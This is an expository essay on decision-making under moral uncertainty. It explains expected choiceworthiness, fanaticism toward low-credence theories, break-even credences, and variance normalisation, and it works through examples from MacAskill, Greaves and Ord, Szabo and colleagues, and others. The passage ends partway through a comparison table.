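# Fanaticism in Expected-Value Decisions Under Moral Uncertainty, and Variance Normalisation as a Response

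## Moral theories, credences and expected choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or wrong, rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows all the relevant facts, but she does not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

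Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the rule philosophers discuss most for decisions under moral uncertainty. An agent who follows it weights each moral theory's evaluation of an option by her degree of belief in the theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. MEC is open to fanaticism, in which a theory she considers almost certainly false determines her choice because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. One response, variance normalisation, rescales the theories' evaluations before the agent adds them up.

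### Options, credences and choiceworthiness

The options are the single acts or whole plans open to the agent, described so that she must take exactly one. Her credences are her degrees of belief in the moral theories she takes seriously, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1 that sum to 1. A theory may be a complete system, such as a version of utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing), or a position on one disputed question, such as whether killing is worse than letting die.

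An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reason to choose it according to a given theory, and a higher number means a stronger reason. This is not the same as the goodness of the option's consequences. In MacAskill's doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), an option includes the agent's intention and motive as well as the outcome, so a theory on which motives matter can also have a choiceworthiness function.

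The source of the credences is less settled. MacAskill and his co-authors leave open whether they are the credences the agent actually has or the ones her evidence supports. People who build machines have to be more specific. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that a system's designer could set them, or that they could come from a survey of the people affected. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory. Under this definition, a low credence means that a theory has few supporters, whereas for the philosophers it means that the theory is probably false. Limiting the influence of a minority view requires different reasons from limiting the influence of an error.

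### The formula and a worked example

MacAskill's thesis defines the expected choiceworthiness of an option A as a sum over all the theories the agent considers:

EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the agent's credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. Under MEC, she ought to choose an option with the highest EC.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes an agent who can avoid a trivial social awkwardness only by lying. For illustration, Baker gives her credence 1/3 in Kantian deontology, on which lying is seriously wrong even when it does some good, and credence 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which the lie is slightly better because it produces slightly more pleasure.

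| | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth is (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4, and that of lying is (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32. So the agent ought to tell the truth, even though she has a credence of 2/3 that she ought to lie.

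This result comes from the differences in choiceworthiness between the options. Telling the truth is 110 points better than lying according to Kantian deontology and 1 point worse according to utilitarianism. With a credence of p in Kantian deontology and 1 − p in utilitarianism, telling the truth has the higher expected choiceworthiness whenever 110p > 1 − p, or p > 1/111. An agent who was 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism would therefore still have to tell the truth.

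### Why people favour the rule

Following the theory that seems most likely, or choosing the option most likely to be right, is a simpler alternative, but it ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and his co-authors illustrate this with a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives at a welfare level of 50, half of what she would have if healthy. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, to 100. If Susan splits the drug, both survive at 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's.

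Giving everything to Anne is worth 50 on either view. Giving everything to Charlotte is worth 0 if chimpanzees do not count and 100 if they do, and splitting the drug is worth 49 or 98 respectively. The expected choiceworthiness is therefore 50 for Anne, 50 for Charlotte and 73.5 for the split. Most people would probably agree that Susan should split the drug, since either of the other choices risks a grave wrong to avoid a slight one. Yet the split is not the best option on either view, so a rule of choosing the option most likely to be right can never select it. The "ought" in MEC also differs from the "ought" of any single moral theory, because under MEC she ought to split the drug even though she is certain that doing so is, strictly, a little wrong.

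The more general argument is that moral uncertainty should be treated like factual uncertainty, for which the standard advice is to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the outcomes are. MacAskill and his co-authors argue that it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even though moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been different. Their example is a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit could not have been different either, but someone who has not worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for the bet.

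They add the case of Sophie, who is certain that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is factual (about what chickens can experience) or moral (about what makes something a person). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, Sophie might have good reason to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

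These arguments support equal treatment better than they support the formula. As Baker notes, MEC in its original form is risk-neutral. A risk-neutral agent who cares about dollars prefers a coin toss for $100 or nothing to a certain $49, because the toss is worth $50 on average. MEC treats choiceworthiness the same way. Some decision theorists think a rational agent may be more cautious. MacAskill and his co-authors are open to this, and say that if a cautious rule is right for factual uncertainty, it is right for moral uncertainty too.

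Other philosophers reject the project altogether, holding that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on her beliefs about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden among them. Against this view, MacAskill and his co-authors describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally and thinks that animal welfare probably does not matter, but is not sure. Since the risotto carries no moral risk, it seems clear that in some sense she should choose it. The example is persuasive, but almost any rule that takes moral uncertainty into account would give the same answer, so it does not support MEC in particular.

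The rule may also make moral argument too easy. Weatherson (2002), in the review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, observed that people rarely feel moral doubt about eating tofu curry or writing a cheque to Oxfam, but may feel some about eating sirloin or spending frivolously, even if Peter Singer's arguments have not fully convinced them. If a little doubt is enough to decide the matter, Singer does not have to show that he is right. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that a person also has some reason to spend money on herself, and that the calculation should include it. They take the cost of saving a child's life to be about $3,200. They estimate, very roughly, that the stakes if Singer is right are at least ten times the stakes if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times. On those figures, a person with 10 per cent credence in Singer's view should give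 the money, and a person with less than 1 per cent credence may keep it. This reply seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the estimate of how the stakes compare.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The formula only works with numbers that can be meaningfully averaged, and some moral theories only rank options. According to MacAskill and his co-authors, Kant's theory is plausibly one of these. On this theory, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but there is no answer to whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help. Such a theory has an ordinal scale, which means that any numbers in the right order represent it equally well, whether 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 1,000. If the function CW represents the theory, so does f(CW) for any strictly increasing function f. Averaging these numbers is meaningless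 because the result depends on which set someone happened to choose. Baker's Kantian column therefore assumes more structure than Kant's own theory may have.

On an interval scale, the sizes of the differences are also meaningful. For example, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, and this remains true after conversion to Fahrenheit, although every number changes. If CW represents an interval-scale theory, so does any positive affine transformation of it, k × CW + c, where k is any positive number and c is any number.

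A theory can get an interval scale from the way it ranks gambles. If a version of utilitarianism holds that saving one person for certain is as choiceworthy as a coin toss between saving nobody and saving two people, then the step from saving nobody to saving one is the same size as the step from saving one to saving two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any ranking of gambles that meets a few consistency conditions yields such a scale. Many theories meet these conditions, but theories that stay close to common-sense judgement often do not.

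### The arbitrary unit

MEC has a problem even when every theory has an interval scale. Kantian deontology does not require the numbers 10 and −100. Dividing both by 100 gives 0.1 and −1, which represent the same theory, with the same ranking and the same ratios between differences in choiceworthiness. This rescaling does not change the credences.

| | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
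|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Lie | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Now the agent ought to lie, although the only change is in the unit for one column. Her views and both theories are the same as before.

Adding a constant to a theory's column does not change the ranking of the options. If Kantian deontology gives 110 and 0 in place of 10 and −100, both totals rise by the same amount and truth-telling stays 36 points ahead. Multiplying a column can change the ranking, because the formula also multiplies each theory's numbers by its credence. Dividing the Kantian numbers by 100 therefore has the same effect on the decision as dividing the weight on Kantian deontology by 100, which leaves it with about half a per cent of the total weight, below the threshold of 1/111. Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate this with units of measurement. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are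 in "micro-utils", the theory in micro-utils gets undue weight because its numbers are a million times larger.

To apply MEC, the agent needs an intertheoretic comparison, which compares the size of a choiceworthiness difference in one theory with the size of a difference in another. She needs to know only how the units compare, not whether an option's overall level is higher on one theory than on another. This was easy in Susan's case, because both views value human welfare in the same way and differ only about chimpanzees. It is much harder to compare a utilitarian theory, on which four extra deaths are the worse outcome, with a theory that forbids killing an innocent person to prevent them. Philosophers disagree about whether such theories share a scale.

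### How the idea developed

Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century about whether a person may do something that is only probably permissible, but the modern literature is young and small. Lockhart (2000) adapted decision theory to moral uncertainty in the first modern book on the subject. Jacob Ross's *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006), which asks which ethical theories deserve acceptance, already discusses fanaticism. MacAskill's 2014 thesis defended maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) for theories with comparable interval scales and proposed other methods for theories without them. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) noted that many people treated MEC as the default although hardly anyone had argued for it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord made the fullest case for it in their 2020 book, where they counted only one earlier modern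 book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with moral uncertainty at length. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act ethically, took up the idea at about the same time. Ecoffet and Lehman applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In that setting, MEC amounts to training on a credence-weighted sum of the theories' rewards. Szabo and colleagues then gave fanaticism its first formal definition and proved that MEC meets it.

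## Testing whether a low-credence theory controls the decision

Two short calculations help show whether a theory with very low credence is controlling a choice. The first finds the credence at which MEC starts to select the theory's preferred option. The second repeats the MEC calculation without the theory to see whether the choice changes.

### The break-even credence

Suppose that an agent has to choose between options A and B, and that she takes only two theories seriously. A is better than B by G units of choiceworthiness according to the theory she suspects of having too much influence. B is better than A by g units according to its rival. If her credence in the suspect theory is p, her credence in the rival is 1 − p, and A has the higher expected choiceworthiness when

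p × G > (1 − p) × g

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (g + G) > g, so the suspect theory prevails when

p > g / (g + G)

The right-hand side is the break-even credence. It is 1/2 when the two gaps are equal, so the more probable theory decides the choice. It is 1/100 when G is 99 times as large as g. The threshold of 1/111 for Baker's agent, who could avoid an awkward moment by lying, came from gaps of 1 and 110. MacAskill and colleagues give an example that infers the relative size of the gaps from the choice and the credences. If it is right to follow a theory with 10 per cent credence over a rival with 90 per cent, the gap according to the less probable theory must be at least nine times as large.

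Baker also describes a more extreme case. According to a moderate theory, the first option is worth 10 and the second is worth 5. According to a fanatical theory, the first is worth 5 and the second is worth 1,000,000. The gaps are 5 and 999,995, so the break-even credence in the fanatical theory is exactly 5 in a million. Baker's agent has a credence of 10 in a million in that theory, so it prevails, with an expected choiceworthiness of about 15 for the second option and about 10 for the first.

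With more than two theories, the agent multiplies each theory's gap by her credence in that theory, counts the result as positive if the theory favours A and negative if it favours B, and adds up the results. With more than two options, she compares them in pairs.

### The firefighting robot

Szabo and colleagues illustrate fanaticism with a small robot that helps a fire brigade. The robot reaches a smoke-filled hallway about five minutes before the firefighters can, and has time to deal with only one of two rooms. In the room on the right, a collapsed person will die unless the robot holds back the flames with its extinguisher. The room on the left is behind a closed door, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the four people who live there are still inside. The robot could break down the door just in time for the firefighters to arrive.

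The robot's version of utilitarianism favours the left room, where it can expect to save two people instead of one. Its version of deontology favours the right room, because it includes an absolute duty to save a person in immediate danger. Almost all of the robot's stakeholders are utilitarians, so its credence in deontology is only 0.01.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
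|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes to the room on the right. The gap between the rooms is 9,000 according to deontology and 1 according to utilitarianism, so deontology determines the choice at any credence above 1/9001, or about 0.011 per cent. The robot's actual credence in deontology is about 90 times that. Even if only one of 9,000 stakeholders supported deontology, the robot would still go right.

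This threshold depends on the choice of units, as the verdict on Baker's lie did. Szabo and colleagues assume that both theories already share a scale, and they base the values on similar examples in the literature. If the deontological values were 10,000 times smaller, the break-even credence would be about 53 per cent and the robot would go left. So it seems sensible to calculate the threshold for several plausible units before concluding that the theory itself is the problem.

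### Removing the theory

In the removal test, the agent deletes the suspect theory, scales up the remaining credences to sum to 1, and repeats the calculation. Without deontology, the robot is certain of utilitarianism and goes left, so the choice changes.

Szabo and colleagues use a stricter version of this test to define a dominant subset of theories. A subset is dominant if it would rank the options on its own the same way as all the theories do together, and if the remaining theories would rank them differently on their own. Deontology meets both conditions in the robot's case.

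This definition usefully covers groups of theories as well as single ones. Suppose the robot had a credence of 0.005 in each of two versions of deontology, both with the values in the table. If an engineer removed either version, the robot would still go right, because its credence in the other would still be far above 1/9001. Testing the theories one at a time would suggest that neither controlled the decision, although together they do.

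A changed choice is not enough to prove fanaticism, because a low-credence theory may only be breaking a tie. Szabo and colleagues show this by giving the robot a milder deontology, which values the left room at −2 and the right room at −1. Utilitarianism reverses these values, so with equal credence in each theory the robot has no reason to prefer either room. They then add a third theory with a credence of 0.01, which values the left room at −1 and the right room at 0, leaving the other two with credences of 0.495 each. The expected choiceworthiness is now −1.495 for the left room and −1.485 for the right, so the robot goes right. Removing the third theory would restore the tie, but it seems entirely reasonable for that theory to decide the choice when the other two cancel out. Their formal definition of fanaticism therefore concerns a decision rule's systematic vulnerability to low-credence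 theories, not the result of a single choice.

We can tell the two situations apart by shrinking the suspect theory's gap to the size of the largest gap among the other theories and recalculating. The tie-breaker still decides the choice, because its gap was only 1 to begin with. The original deontology no longer does, because it now contributes 0.01 for the right room, against utilitarianism's 0.99 for the left.

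A false alarm can also arise when the dominant theory is indifferent between the options. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, consider an agent who has a credence of 0.999 in a theory on which all options are equally good and splits the remaining 0.001 equally between two other theories. Those two theories settle every choice she makes, just as they would if she had a credence of one half in each. The dominant theory's gap is zero, so the break-even credence is also zero. This is harmless because nothing is lost according to the theory she almost fully believes.

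Large stakes are not always a sign of a fault either. As Greaves and Ord point out, people lock their bicycles although the chance of theft on a given day is probably below 5 per cent, and insure their homes although the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1 per cent. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of the physicist Edward Teller, who suggested before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but this was no reason to think that destroying the planet would be less bad. MacAskill and colleagues think the same is true of moral theories with high stakes.

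The tests can therefore show that a theory controls a choice, and at what credence. Whether this amounts to fanaticism also depends on what counts as a very low credence, which Szabo and colleagues deliberately leave open.

### Large finite stakes

Population ethics provides some of the clearest cases in which finite stakes are enough for a theory to dominate. An agent may be certain that only happiness matters and still be unsure whether to rank possible worlds by their total happiness or by their average happiness. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, describes a policy that would increase the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, from x to x/2. Total happiness would rise from 6 billion × x to 12 billion × x, a gain of 6 billion × x. Average happiness would fall by x/2. The x cancels out of the formula, and the break-even credence for the total view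 is

(x/2) / (x/2 + 6,000,000,000x) = 1/12,000,000,001

The agent must therefore adopt the policy unless she is more than 99.9999999916 per cent confident that the average view is right, which seems crazy to Hedden.

She could try to fix this by multiplying all the average view's values by a large constant, but it is unclear which one. If she multiplies them by 6 billion and gives the two views equal credence, she will accept the halving of average happiness only when the new population is above 18 billion. If she multiplies them by 60 billion, the threshold rises to 72 billion. Hedden objects that any such threshold looks arbitrary, because neither theory determines where it should be.

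Greaves and Ord reach a more general result about the Total View, according to which the value of a state of affairs is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. They apply the same expected-value rule to it and to several rivals, including the Average View and person-affecting views, which count only the wellbeing of people who already exist or will exist whatever the agent does. For any credence in the Total View above zero, the rule favours the option that is better according to the Total View if enough people are at stake. This holds however the theories' units are compared, as long as the comparison does not change with population size.

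The break-even formula, g/(g + G), shows two ways a low-credence theory can control the decision. In one scenario, the agent can add a single person whose life is worth living but whose wellbeing, b, is below the average, a. According to the Total View, this is an improvement of b whatever the size of the existing population, n. According to the Average View, it is a loss of (a − b)/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. In another scenario, the present generation can make itself slightly better off by accepting a small risk of extinction. The benefit is fixed, but the loss according to the Total View grows without limit as the possible future population grows. The ratio g/(g + G) approaches zero in both scenarios, because g shrinks in the first and G grows in the second.

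Greaves and Ord also estimate whether this would happen with realistic numbers. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century, each living for 100 years, which makes 70 trillion future lives. Reducing the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 is then worth 700 million lives on the Total View. If the present generation gives up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime wellbeing to do this, it loses the equivalent of 7 million lives. The net gain on the Total View is 693 million lives, 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so the break-even credence in the Total View is 1 per cent. A similar calculation for settling 100,000 other planets gives a ratio of 100 million to one. These figures assume that both theories place the same value on a given benefit to someone who already exists. Greaves and Ord consider this assumption natural,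 but they say that other methods of comparison could give quite different results.

A mixture of views may also control the decision. On a critical-level view, adding a person improves the world only if that person's wellbeing is above some critical level α. The Total View sets α to zero. Greaves and Ord note that a credence of 40 per cent in the Total View and 10 per cent in a critical-level view has the same effect as a credence of 50 per cent in a single view with a critical level of α/5. If the critical levels are high enough, the mixture can favour a smaller population.

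Some readers will take these results as a reason to reject expected-value reasoning about moral theories. Greaves and Ord do not think this is unreasonable, but they ask whether the cases are more like home insurance or more like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom. In Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks the victim for her wallet and promises to use secret powers to give her any finite benefit she names. She does not believe him but cannot rule it out completely. Here g is the value of the wallet and G is the promised benefit. The victim can name a benefit large enough to push the break-even credence below her credence in the stranger's powers, however tiny that is. Maximising expected utility then seems to require her to hand over the wallet, which seems wrong.

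Greaves and Ord think that their cases about extinction and space settlement are closer to insurance. They suggest that an honest enquirer's credence in the Total View and its critical-level relatives should probably be at least 1 per cent. Her credence that it is extremely good to set cats on fire for fun should be well under 0.0001 per cent, and it would be absurd for her to base her decisions on such a view. This distinction seems right, but which side a case falls on depends on the agent's credence. Someone who supports space settlement because she has 10 per cent credence in the Total View is not fanatical in the sense of acting on a theory she almost entirely rejects. On the same figures, someone with a credence of one in a million would also have to support it, and her case looks much more like the mugging.

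### Amplified theories and heavy tails

The examples so far treat each theory's stakes as fixed, but an agent may be unsure how high they are. MacAskill and colleagues define an amplified version of a theory as one that ranks options the same way and keeps the same ratios between differences in choiceworthiness, but makes those differences larger. For example, a woman who has always thought that her family's welfare matters more than strangers' may come to believe that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that her family matters less than she had thought, or that strangers matter as much as she had thought her family did. Both conclusions lead to the same form of utilitarianism, but the stakes are higher in the second case.

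MacAskill and colleagues hold that multiplying a theory's choiceworthiness values by any positive number gives a distinct theory, and that an agent should spread her credence over these versions. They think a version whose values are a million times larger than seems natural clearly deserves much less credence. Greaves and Ord call such theories "hysterical" and say that an agent can easily prevent them from dominating by giving them very low credence.

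This is difficult because the credence has to fall faster than the stakes rise. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in a theory with a gap of 1 between two options. She spreads the remaining 0.01 over amplified versions of a rival theory that favours the other option. The mildest version also has a gap of 1, and each later version has ten times the gap of the one before and half the credence.

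| Amplification of the rival | Credence | Gap | Credence × gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 10 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.125% | 100 | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| 1,000 | 0.0625% | 1,000 | 0.625 | 0.780 |
| 10,000 | 0.03125% | 10,000 | 3.125 | 3.905 |

Each row contributes five times as much as the row above it, because the gap is ten times larger and the credence is half as large. The more probable theory contributes 0.99, so the first five versions of the rival are enough to outweigh it. The series is infinite, and its sum grows beyond any finite number even though the credences add up to only 1 per cent. If each tenfold amplification got a twentieth of the previous credence, the contributions would halve at each step and total only about 0.019. When the credence falls at a constant rate, the sum is finite only if each drop is more than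 tenfold. With a drop of exactly tenfold, every version contributes the same amount and the sum still grows without limit.

A single theory can create the same difficulty if it is heavy-tailed, meaning it gives a few options or outcomes values enormously far from the rest. The standard model is the St. Petersburg game, described in *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill 2024). A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and receives $2ⁿ, where n is the number of flips. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected payment is (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ..., which is 1 + 1 + 1 without end. If an option's outcomes have this pattern of probabilities and values according to some moral theory, the option's expected choiceworthiness is infinite under that theory alone.

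Amplifications also make the removal test less reliable. If the agent deletes one version of the rival, or even the first thousand, the rest of the series still diverges and the choice stays the same, so she has to remove the whole family at once. The theory she favours also has amplifications. If both families' contributions diverge, they give infinite sums in favour of opposite options, and the difference between those sums is undefined.

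How quickly credence should fall is an open question. Baker argues that the agent does not know that every extreme amplification is false. A theory and its amplified version give the same verdicts for the same kinds of reasons, and neither is simpler or explains more, so the agent has little but raw intuition to choose between them. Baker contrasts this with the mugger case, where the hypothesis that the mugger is lying is a much better explanation than secret powers. Baker's argument is a good reason to give amplifications some credence, but it does not show that credence should fall as slowly as in the table. Still, an agent who relies only on intuition may struggle to defend a more than tenfold drop at every step.

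### Infinite stakes

According to absolutist theories, some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a natural way to represent this in MEC, by giving a forbidden act a choiceworthiness of minus infinity. The break-even credence is then zero, since minus infinity multiplied by any positive credence is still minus infinity. If the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that lying is absolutely forbidden, and no other theory has infinite stakes, then under MEC she must not lie even to save many lives.

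MEC may give no answer when the agent has credence in several such theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if one theory absolutely forbids a lie, the agent should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let people die by refusing to lie. More generally, for every option, she will have some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong and some in a theory on which it is infinitely right. Every option's expected choiceworthiness then includes both plus infinity and minus infinity, and their sum is undefined. MEC can therefore never recommend one option over another, which they say "simply breaks MEC". The removal test does not help here, because there is no original choice to compare with the new one.

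One of the two ways Baker considers of getting an answer is to choose the option whose probability of an infinitely good result most exceeds its probability of an infinitely bad one. This rule ignores finite outcomes. Suppose two options each carry a tiny chance of infinite value, an even tinier chance of infinite disvalue and a near certainty of enormous suffering, while a third guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of good. The rule selects one of the first two.

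The other is to use surreal numbers, a number system with infinite quantities that follow more of the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Subtracting the infinite number ω from itself gives 0, and half of ω is smaller than ω, so the expected values are no longer undefined and the agent can compare options that involve infinite stakes. But a billionth of ω is still larger than any finite number, so a theory with infinite stakes and a credence of one in a billion still outweighs every theory with finite stakes.

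## Rescaling theories to equal variance

The break-even credence depends on the unit for each theory's choiceworthiness, and many pairs of theories have no obvious common unit. Variance normalisation supplies one by rescaling each theory's values to have the same standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Multiplying all of a theory's values by a thousand then makes no difference to the decision. The method requires a finite standard deviation, so it does not apply to theories with infinite stakes.

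### The procedure

An agent who uses variance voting takes the following steps.

1. For each theory Tᵢ, she finds the mean μᵢ of its choiceworthiness values over the options.
2. She finds the standard deviation σᵢ by squaring each value's distance from the mean, averaging the squares and taking the square root.
3. She subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, which gives zᵢ(A) = (CWᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ for each option A.
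4. She multiplies each result by her credence in the theory and adds up the products for each option.
5. She chooses an option with the highest total.

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so equalising one equalises the other. Statisticians call the rescaled values z-scores and use them to compare quantities measured in different units. Only dividing by the standard deviation affects decisions. Subtracting the mean is a convenience that shifts every option's total by the same amount.

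If a theory ranks all the options equally, its standard deviation is zero, so step 3 would divide by zero. The agent leaves such a theory as it is, since it favours no option on any scale.

MacAskill and colleagues give an example with three options and two theories, T1 and T2. The results below assume a credence of one half in each theory.

| | T1 | T2 | MEC, original values | T1 rescaled | T2 rescaled | Variance voting |
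|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

T1 has a mean of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 4.50, while T2 has a mean of 63.33 and a standard deviation of 44.97. Under MEC with the original values, the agent chooses C, which is the worst option according to T1 and only slightly better than B according to T2. Under variance voting, she chooses B, which is nearly the best option according to both.

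This becomes a case of fanaticism if we multiply T2's values by 1,000 and cut the agent's credence in T2 to 0.1 per cent. The expected choiceworthiness is now about 10 for A, 99 for B and 100 for C, so MEC still selects C. Rescaling T2 to equal variance gives the same values as before, because its mean and standard deviation have also grown a thousandfold. The variance-voting totals are 0.81 for A, 0.59 for B and −1.41 for C, so the agent chooses A, the best option according to the theory she almost fully believes.

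Credence still matters under variance voting. The agent chooses A if her credence in T2 is below 10 per cent, B if it is between 10 and 90 per cent, and C if it is above 90 per cent. These thresholds are the same whether T2's best option is worth 100 or 100,000.

In this example, almost any sensible measure of spread would lead her to divide T2 by ten, because T2 contains the same three values as T1, multiplied by ten and assigned to the options in reverse order. The example therefore does not show why she should use the variance rather than another measure. The measures disagree when the theories' values have different patterns.

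### Equal range and other yardsticks

The oldest proposal in the modern literature is Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. Under this principle, the agent treats each theory's best available option as equally right and each theory's worst as equally wrong, so all theories have the same range. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Economists who compare different people's preferences call the same idea the zero-one rule.

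Lockhart defended the principle as fair competition among theories, similar to counting every voter's ballot equally however strongly the voters feel. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli (2013) makes several objections in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, some of which concern the use of only the options in the present choice. Another is that the principle is arbitrary, because the agent could just as well equalise the distance between the mean and the maximum. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier made a similar complaint about the zero-one rule, pointing out that one could give the worst option a value of 0 and make the values of all the options sum to 1. With n options, that sum is n times the distance between the minimum and the mean, so Sen's method equalises that distance as long as every theory covers the same number of options.

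Sen and Sepielli offered these yardsticks as counterexamples, not recommendations. But the charge of arbitrariness is still serious, because a free choice of yardstick lets someone decide which theory wins.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some ways of scaling theories better satisfy the principle of equal say, which holds that theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision. They show how a choice of scale that seems harmless can violate this principle. If the agent scales average and total utilitarianism to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will decide almost every real choice about population, as in Hedden's example. Average utilitarianism will decide almost all of these choices if she instead makes the theories agree about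 worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people.

The same principle counts against the alternatives from Sen and Sepielli. Suppose there are ten options. According to one theory, nine are worth 1 and one is worth 0. According to another, nine are worth 0 and one is worth 1. Because the theories are mirror images, equal say seems to require that a difference of 1 count the same in both. But the distance from the mean to the maximum is 0.1 in the first theory and 0.9 in the second. Equalising this distance makes the first theory's differences count nine times as much as the second's, so the second needs a credence above 90 per cent to prevail in a direct conflict. Equalising the distance from the minimum to the mean has the opposite effect. Equal range and equal variance both treat the two theories alike.

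### Sophie and the murderer at the door

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the case of Sophie to show what is wrong with equal range. She has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory, on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 99 per cent in a bounded form of utilitarianism, on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying.

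If both theories have the same range, a lie is as bad according to absolutism as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is according to utilitarianism. So Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

We can check this with the break-even formula. Suppose Sophie's family has four members, a happy life is worth 1 and a life of agony is worth −1. The utilitarian range is then 20 billion, and saving the family is worth 4, or one five-billionth of the range. If lying loses the whole range of value on the absolutist theory, the break-even credence in absolutism is about one in five billion. The credence of 0.000001 per cent is 50 times as high. Equalising ranges, which was meant to treat all theories fairly, therefore also produces fanaticism here.

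Rescaling theories to equal range ignores everything between the best and worst options. Under the absolutist theory, almost every option is at one end of the scale or the other, so a typical conflict involves the full range. Under bounded utilitarianism, nearly all options are close together, but a few extreme ones stretch the range and make every ordinary difference tiny by comparison.

Giving theories equal variance reduces this effect, but perhaps not enough to save Sophie's family. When a theory has only two levels of choiceworthiness, the gap between them is at least two standard deviations. With 1 per cent credence in absolutism, variance voting lets Sophie lie only if four lives are worth more than about 0.02 standard deviations according to utilitarianism, which requires a standard deviation below about 200 lives. Options worth plus or minus ten billion lives would push the standard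 deviation above that level unless they made up less than about four in ten quadrillion of all options. Variance voting therefore permits the lie, as most people want, only if such options are that rare or get almost no weight.

### A hundred options

A smaller example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose there are 100 options. According to Theory 1, half are worth 0 and half are worth 1. According to Theory 2, one is worth 0, one is worth 1, and the other 98 are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51.

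Suppose also that the agent is choosing between two of the 98 ordinary options. Theory 1 favours one by 1, and Theory 2 favours the other by 0.02, the largest gap between ordinary options. The following table gives the credence at which Theory 1 starts to prevail. It includes two more measures from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two options picked at random, and the mean absolute deviation from the median is the average distance between an option and the middle one.

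| Quantity made equal | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Break-even credence in Theory 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% |
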